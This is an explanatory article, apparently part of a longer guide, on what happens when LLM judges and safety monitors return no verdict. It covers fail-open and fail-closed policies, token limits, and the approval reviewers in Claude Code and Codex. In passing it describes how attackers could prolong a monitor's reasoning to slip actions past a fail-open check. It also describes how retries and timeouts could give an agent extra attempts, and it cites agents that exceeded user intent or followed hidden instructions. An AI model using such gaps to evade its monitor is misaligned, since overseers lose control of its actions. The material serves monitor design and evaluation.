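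If the second judge applies a different standard, it can bias a comparison in which one system has more missing verdicts. In the earlier example, system A had 80 missing verdicts out of 1,000 and system B had 10. If the second judge passes 60% of these replies and the first would have passed 40%, the switch raises A's pass rate by 1.6 points and B's by 0.2. As with a hand check, having the second judge grade some replies that already have verdicts would reveal the difference in standards.

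The second judge should also make different mistakes from the first. In *SLMJury*, the best three-judge vote was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their errors. Huang and colleagues found that two members of their three-judge panel approved 92–99% of what they judged, so the third made nearly all the real decisions.

SLMJury tested debates in which three judges criticised each other's verdicts for up to five rounds. The best debate was less accurate than its strongest member alone, and incorrect judges often persuaded correct ones to change their verdicts. Hamdi and colleagues instead kept their three judges apart and had a fourth model, GPT-6 Astra, settle any disagreement.

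### Allowing "unclear"

An "unclear" option lets a judge stop when it can't choose. No study appears to have tested whether this reduces missing verdicts. The available evidence shows only that some judges use such options too little and others use them too much.

The judges in *Cherry-pick Override* often passed over the "conflicting" option, and at least one seemed to do so before it reached the verdict field. Adding an option to that field may therefore have little effect unless the judge is also instructed to consider it while reasoning.

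*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found the opposite problem. Of its 300 claims, the evidence clearly supported or refuted 210, but one judge, a Nemotron model, gave a definite verdict on only 79. The Tribunal, a system in which several model roles examine a claim, abstained on 132 claims. A single 9-billion-parameter judge had been right about 63 of those, so the abstentions discarded almost as many correct verdicts as wrong ones.

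An "unclear" verdict is more useful if the judge must also output a reason. If the stated reason is that two rules conflict, the team can decide which has priority and rerun the items. If the stated reason is that information is missing, the team can add it or accept that the item has no answer.

### An order for the remedies

A team should start with changes that apply to every item and leave special treatment for the few that still have no verdict.

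1. Read a sample of the failed replies and fix any errors in the parser or the request settings.
2. Test the judge on a small set of items. Start with a normal reasoning budget, the developer's recommended temperature, and a schema that puts the explanation before the verdict. Set the output limit well above the length of most successful traces. State which rule wins in a conflict, and allow "unclear" if the team can use that answer. If people agree with the judge's one-word verdicts as often as with its reasoned ones, use the one-word version.
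3. Run every item with the final settings. Retry calls that fail because of outages. If a judge reaches its output limit, allow a small fixed number of retries, such as two, and use the same number for every system in the comparison.
4. Run the remaining items once with a much higher limit.
5. Ask a person to grade whatever is left. If there are too many items, use a second judge or a forced verdict, and have a person check a random sample.

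The first two steps need only be described in the documentation, because they affect all items equally. Verdicts from the last two steps need to be marked in each record, because only items that the normal procedure failed to decide receive them. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* similarly treats a larger token allowance or a retry policy as a separate configuration with its own quality and cost.

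The team also needs to mark any verdict it got by retrying after the judge reached its limit, because the retry may have selected an unusually quick run. A verdict from a retry after an outage doesn't need marking if the settings stayed the same. The team can then calculate its main result with and without the marked verdicts and publish both.

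## What happens when an automated monitor returns no verdict?

A *monitor* is a judge that watches a system in use. If it returns no verdict when the system is about to send a message, delete a file or make a payment, that action must either go ahead or be held while the verdict is missing. A team running a benchmark has more time, because it can leave a missing verdict blank and decide weeks later how to count it.

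Suppose the pharmacy's judge checked every reply before the customer saw it. While the judge alternates between "yes" and "no", the customer waits for an answer about ibuprofen. When the judge runs out of tokens, the software could send the reply, withhold it, ask a pharmacist or run a different check. If nobody chose one of these in advance, the result depends on how the code happens to handle a missing verdict. For example, code that blocks a reply only when the verdict is "yes" will send this one, because the verdict is empty.

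### Four ways to treat the action

A monitor *fails open* if the system lets an action through when no usable verdict arrives, and *fails closed* if the system blocks it. Failing open keeps the service running while the monitor is down, but removes the protection without anyone noticing. Failing closed keeps the protection, but every fault in the monitor interrupts legitimate work. Blocking may also do more harm than letting the action run unreviewed, for example if the action would shut a leaking valve or repair a server under attack.

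The system can also hold the action until a person decides. This needs a second default in case nobody answers, for example when the system runs overnight.

A simpler fallback, such as a list of forbidden commands or a small classifier, returns a verdict quickly and can't get stuck in a loop. But it receives the hardest cases, the ones the main monitor couldn't decide. If the pharmacy's fallback blocked any reply containing a dose in milligrams, it would still allow "most adults follow the dose on the packet", the reply on which the judge couldn't reach a verdict.

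The options also depend on when the review happens. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) distinguishes blocking monitors, which work in real time and can stop an action, from async monitors, which often review a batch of finished sessions.

| Response to a missing verdict | Review before the action | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | The action runs unreviewed | The session counts as clear |
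| Fail closed | The action doesn't run | The system raises an alert or pauses further work |
| Hold for a person | The action waits | The session joins a review queue |
| Simpler fallback | A quick check decides | A quick check decides whether to raise an alert |

A blocking monitor also has a deadline, and a verdict that arrives after it has the same effect as no verdict. At an illustrative speed of 50 tokens per second, a judge takes 82 seconds to write 4,096 tokens and almost 11 minutes to write 32,768. Raising the output limit can therefore let a slow benchmark judge reach a verdict without helping a blocking monitor. A monitor that reviews finished sessions has time to wait for a verdict, but it finds harm too late to prevent it.

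### A monitor with too few tokens

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) asked three reasoning models, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate the safety risk of 100 inputs from 0 to 1 and reply with only a number. Half of the inputs were harmful and half were benign. With an output limit of 16 tokens, none of the models gave a usable score for any input, because they spent all 16 tokens on hidden reasoning and returned empty replies.

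With a 500-token limit, o3 and o4-mini scored all 100 inputs and Gemini scored 99. The scores separated harmful inputs from benign ones almost perfectly. For every model, harmful inputs averaged at least 0.98 and benign inputs at most 0.02. These models date from 2025, but newer reasoning models can run out of tokens in the same way.

In an earlier test, Leong's software recorded empty replies as 1.0, the most dangerous score. This caused false alarms on benign requests and made the models seem to rate everything as unsafe. If the software had recorded them as 0, a monitor with the 16-token limit would have let every harmful input through. Leong did not use that default and has no data on how common such low limits are in practice.

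The empty replies came with no error or refusal, although the log showed that reasoning had used exactly 16 tokens.

Leong then tested o3 at a range of limits. The harmful inputs in this test ended in a string of characters meant to fool safety classifiers. For each type of input, the share with a usable score roughly followed an S-shaped curve:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*T* − *T*₅₀)))

Here *T* is the output limit, *T*₅₀ is the limit at which half of the replies contain a score, and *k* sets how steeply the curve rises. For benign inputs, *T*₅₀ was 46 tokens and *k* was 0.173. For harmful inputs, *T*₅₀ was 117 tokens and *k* was 0.047. The table shows what these curves imply.

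| Output limit (tokens) | Benign inputs with a score | Harmful inputs with a score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67% | 4% |
| 80 | 99.7% | 15% |
| 120 | Nearly 100% | 54% |
| 200 | Nearly 100% | 98% |

The set-up in the 80-token row is dangerous because a team that tested the monitor on everyday requests would see almost no missing scores, yet the monitor would give no score to about 85% of the harmful inputs. The actual replies were close to the curve at this point, with scores for 13% of the harmful inputs.

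It is unclear why the harmful inputs needed more room. They differed from the benign ones in content, length and the added string, and Leong did not test these differences separately. The limits were also tiny compared with the thousands of tokens that most judges receive. The experiment shows that missing scores can occur mainly on harmful inputs, but it doesn't show how often this happens at ordinary limits.

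### When silence is evidence

In an invented example, a system takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor returns no verdict on 20 of the harmful actions and 99 of the harmless ones. It catches 72 of the other 80 harmful actions.

*Recall* is the share of harmful actions that a monitor catches. If the team drops the cases with no verdict, recall is 72 out of 80, or 90%. But the team couldn't run a system that leaves those cases out, because each action must either happen or not. The table shows the result of each policy, assuming that a careful reviewer stops 18 of the 20 unjudged harmful actions and a simple fallback stops 12.

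| Policy for missing verdicts | Harmful actions stopped | Recall | Extra harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 72 | 72% | 0 |
| Fail closed | 92 | 92% | 99 |
| Careful human reviewer | 90 | 90% | 5 |
| Simple fallback | 84 | 84% | 10 |

Only 119 of the 10,000 actions (1.2%) have no verdict, but 20 of them are harmful. An action without a verdict therefore has a 17% chance of being harmful, compared with 1% for an action chosen at random. If the monitor rarely raises false alarms, an action it has cleared has about a 1 in 1,200 chance of being harmful. A system that fails open treats actions without a verdict as if the monitor had cleared them, even though about 1 in 6 is harmful.

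An operator can use the same numbers to choose between failing open and failing closed. Failing closed stops 99 harmless actions and 20 harmful ones, or about five harmless actions for each harmful one. It is the better policy if one harmful action does more damage than five unnecessary interruptions. If missing verdicts were unrelated to harm, failing closed would stop 99 harmless actions for each harmful one.

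A missing verdict is evidence that an action is harmful only if the monitor fails more often on harmful actions than on harmless ones. An outage is usually unrelated to the action, but the action may be the reason a monitor reaches its output limit. A team can't assume that reaching the limit makes an action suspicious, but it can test this by running the monitor on labelled examples of harmful and harmless actions and recording the cause of each failure.

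Attackers can also build inputs that prolong a model's reasoning. If the monitor fails open, an attacker who prevents a verdict gets an action past it. If it fails closed, the attacker can only interrupt the work, which is usually less serious but could still disable a service.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code is Anthropic's *coding agent*, a model that carries out programming tasks by running commands and editing files. In its auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews actions before they run. Some actions skip this review, including most file reads and edits inside the user's project.

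As of November 2026, auto mode almost always fails closed. The response depends on the cause, as the documentation from Anthropic explains.

| Why there is no verdict | What happens |
|---|---|
| The classifier model is unavailable | The action doesn't run, and the agent usually tries again |
| Claude Code can't parse the classifier's reply | The action doesn't run, but a retry usually succeeds |
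| A separate safety filter refuses the classifier's request | The action doesn't run, and the agent moves on to other tasks |
| The conversation is too long for the classifier | A person decides, or the action doesn't run if nobody is there |
| A check on Anthropic's server times out, breaks off or returns unreadable results | The action doesn't run, and the agent's turn can end after ten such responses in a row |

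A classifier that kept writing until it reached its output limit would probably fall under the second or last row, although the documentation doesn't mention that case. It also doesn't state how often any of these failures happens.

The limit of ten is a safeguard against an agent that keeps requesting an action the monitor can't judge. Each retry takes time and creates another chance that the monitor will approve a harmful action by mistake. Before version 2.1.280, Claude Code denied such actions but never ended the turn.

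Claude Code also tells the agent why an action didn't run. Before version 2.1.225, if a safety filter refused the classifier's request, the agent got the same message as when the classifier judged an action unsafe. Now Claude Code tells the agent that the classifier didn't judge the action, and that retrying won't help because the same conversation would trigger the filter again. These refusals also no longer count towards the limit of three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, at which Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

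Failing closed can be disruptive. Before version 2.1.216 of Claude Code, an expired login made every request to the classifier fail, so auto mode denied every action that needed a check. Claude Code now renews the login and retries the request once.

Auto mode's original design also limited long reasoning. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that first gives a one-token answer and is told to block if in doubt. It reasons about the action and decides again only if that first answer is "block". On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first step flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process blocked 0.4% of them.

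The classifier therefore cleared more than 90% of harmless actions with a single token, which can't loop. If the second step returned nothing, a system that failed closed would be following the only verdict it had, the first step's flag. This is a good use of a simple check, although it doesn't help when the first step wrongly clears a harmful action.

### Codex's approval reviewer

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a *sandbox*, an environment that restricts which files and networks it can reach. It needs approval to go beyond those limits. Users can review these requests themselves or use Auto-review, which sends them to a separate reviewer model.

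The reviewer also fails closed. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex doesn't run the action if it can't build the reviewer's prompt, if the review session fails or if the reply is unreadable. It doesn't run the action after a timeout either, but the app then shows "Timed out" instead of "Denied".

That distinction changes what the agent does next. After a denial, Codex instructs the agent to find a materially safer approach or ask the user, and not to look for a way around the decision. After a timeout, the agent is told that the delay alone doesn't prove the action unsafe, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. This message fits the 10,000-action example, where actions without a verdict were unusually risky but 83% of them were harmless.

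Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. Any outcome other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials, but the documentation doesn't specify whether this includes timeouts. If it does, occasional timeouts could let an agent make more attempts before Codex stops it.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of Auto-review's use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. After four denials the agent found a safer alternative, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

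With so few denials, even rare missing verdicts would noticeably raise the number of stopped actions. If 1% of the 720 reviews ended without a verdict, failing closed would stop about seven more actions, doubling the total. In Anthropic's test, missing verdicts on 0.4% of harmless actions would roughly double the number that auto mode wrongly stops. Neither company's article reports how often its monitor returns no verdict.

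The articles also leave unclear how missing verdicts affect their measures of safety. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied 90.3% of test actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 99.3% of those that followed malicious instructions hidden in content the agent had read. If some of these denials came from failed reviews, the figures would measure the whole system's protection correctly but overstate the reviewer's ability to recognise danger.

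### Can a person take over?

People often approve requests without studying them, so handing unjudged actions to a person may not be safer than applying a fixed rule. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests.

Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests.

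If the reviewer in the 10,000-action example caught 13.6% of the unjudged harmful actions, they would stop about three of the 20. Recall would be 75%, only slightly above the 72% from failing open.

This is probably too pessimistic. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and the dangerous command arrived among many routine requests. A person who saw only the actions the monitor couldn't judge would get far fewer requests and might read them more closely. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests, which suggests they don't approve everything by habit. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product, although the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

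A request for review should therefore look different from a routine one. It should state that the monitor reached no verdict, give the cause, and show the exact action. Otherwise the reviewer may assume that the monitor has already checked the action.

### Reviewing after the action

Claude Code's classifier also reviews finished work by *subagents*, which are agents that the main agent gives part of a task. It reviews the subagent's work and report before the main agent reads the report. If the classifier is unavailable, Claude Code delivers the report anyway, with a note to verify the work before acting on it.

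This is failing open with a warning. Failing open is less risky here than it would be before an action, because the subagent's individual actions have already gone through auto mode's usual checks. But the warning goes to the main agent, not a person, so it helps only if the agent follows it.

Apollo Research studied monitors that review whole sessions after they end. It inserted failures, such as exposed passwords and unauthorised deletions, into real coding sessions, and had 16 models score the severity of 2,904 sessions from 1 to 10. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.8, cost $0.42 per session, while Gemini 3 Flash cost $0.04 and took a median of about 36 seconds.

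The study doesn't report whether any model failed to return a score. It gives the sample size for one comparison as about 2,900, so a few missing scores wouldn't show. The models usually first committed to a score 60–80% of the way through their output, so a reply cut off halfway would often have had no score.

Even a low rate of missing scores could matter in this dataset. If a model gave no score for 1% of sessions, 29 sessions would go unscored. If those were concentrated among the 45 sessions with the highest severity, most of the 45 could go unscored.

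Missing scores also complicate one of Apollo's main recommendations, which is to average scores from different companies' models. In one session, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug ran a full production process without permission. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the session 6, GPT-5.5 scored it 7 and Opus 4.8 scored it 5, for an average of 6.

Suppose a company raises an alert when the average score is 6 or more. If GPT-5.5 returned nothing and the software averaged the other two scores, 6 and 5, the result would be 5.5 and the company would get no alert. Apollo's reference severity for this session was 8, so that would be a serious miss. A safer rule is to calculate the range of averages the missing score could have produced. Here the three-model average could be anywhere from 4 to 7, which includes the threshold, so the software should retry GPT-5.5 or send the session to a person.

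### What a monitor's evaluation should report

An evaluation should report recall over all harmful cases, counting those without a verdict as the real system would treat them. In the 10,000-action example, recall is 72% for a system that fails open and 92% for one that fails closed. The false-alarm rate must count missing verdicts the same way. Otherwise a team could claim the higher recall without reporting the 99 extra interruptions that come with it.

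Evaluations should report the no-verdict rate separately for harmful and harmless cases. In the example, the rates are 20% and 1%. A combined rate depends on the mix of cases, so it can change even if the monitor doesn't. Here it would be 1.2% for actions in use, but 10.5% for a test set that was half harmful. Separate rates also let another team estimate the effect on its own traffic, where harmful actions may be rarer.

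When a monitor is in use, the team running it doesn't know which actions are harmful, so the team should have people label a sample of the actions the monitor didn't judge, including some for each cause of failure.

The reported delay should cover the full time until the system decides what to do, including retries and any wait for a person. A median doesn't show the worst cases. If 1.2% of reviews run until a 60-second deadline and the rest take two seconds, the median is two seconds, but the 99th percentile is 60 seconds.

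If the system hands unjudged actions to people, the evaluation should estimate the reviewers' workload. The example produces 119 unjudged actions for every 10,000, in addition to any ordinary alarms that people review. At two minutes each, reviewing those 119 would take about four hours. The team should also measure how well reviewers perform under that load, for example by adding a few dangerous actions that can't actually run, as Anthropic did with its testers.

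Finally, the team should test what happens when the monitor fails. They can reuse the broken replies from their parser tests, delay another reply past the deadline, and check whether each action runs, stops or goes to a person as intended.
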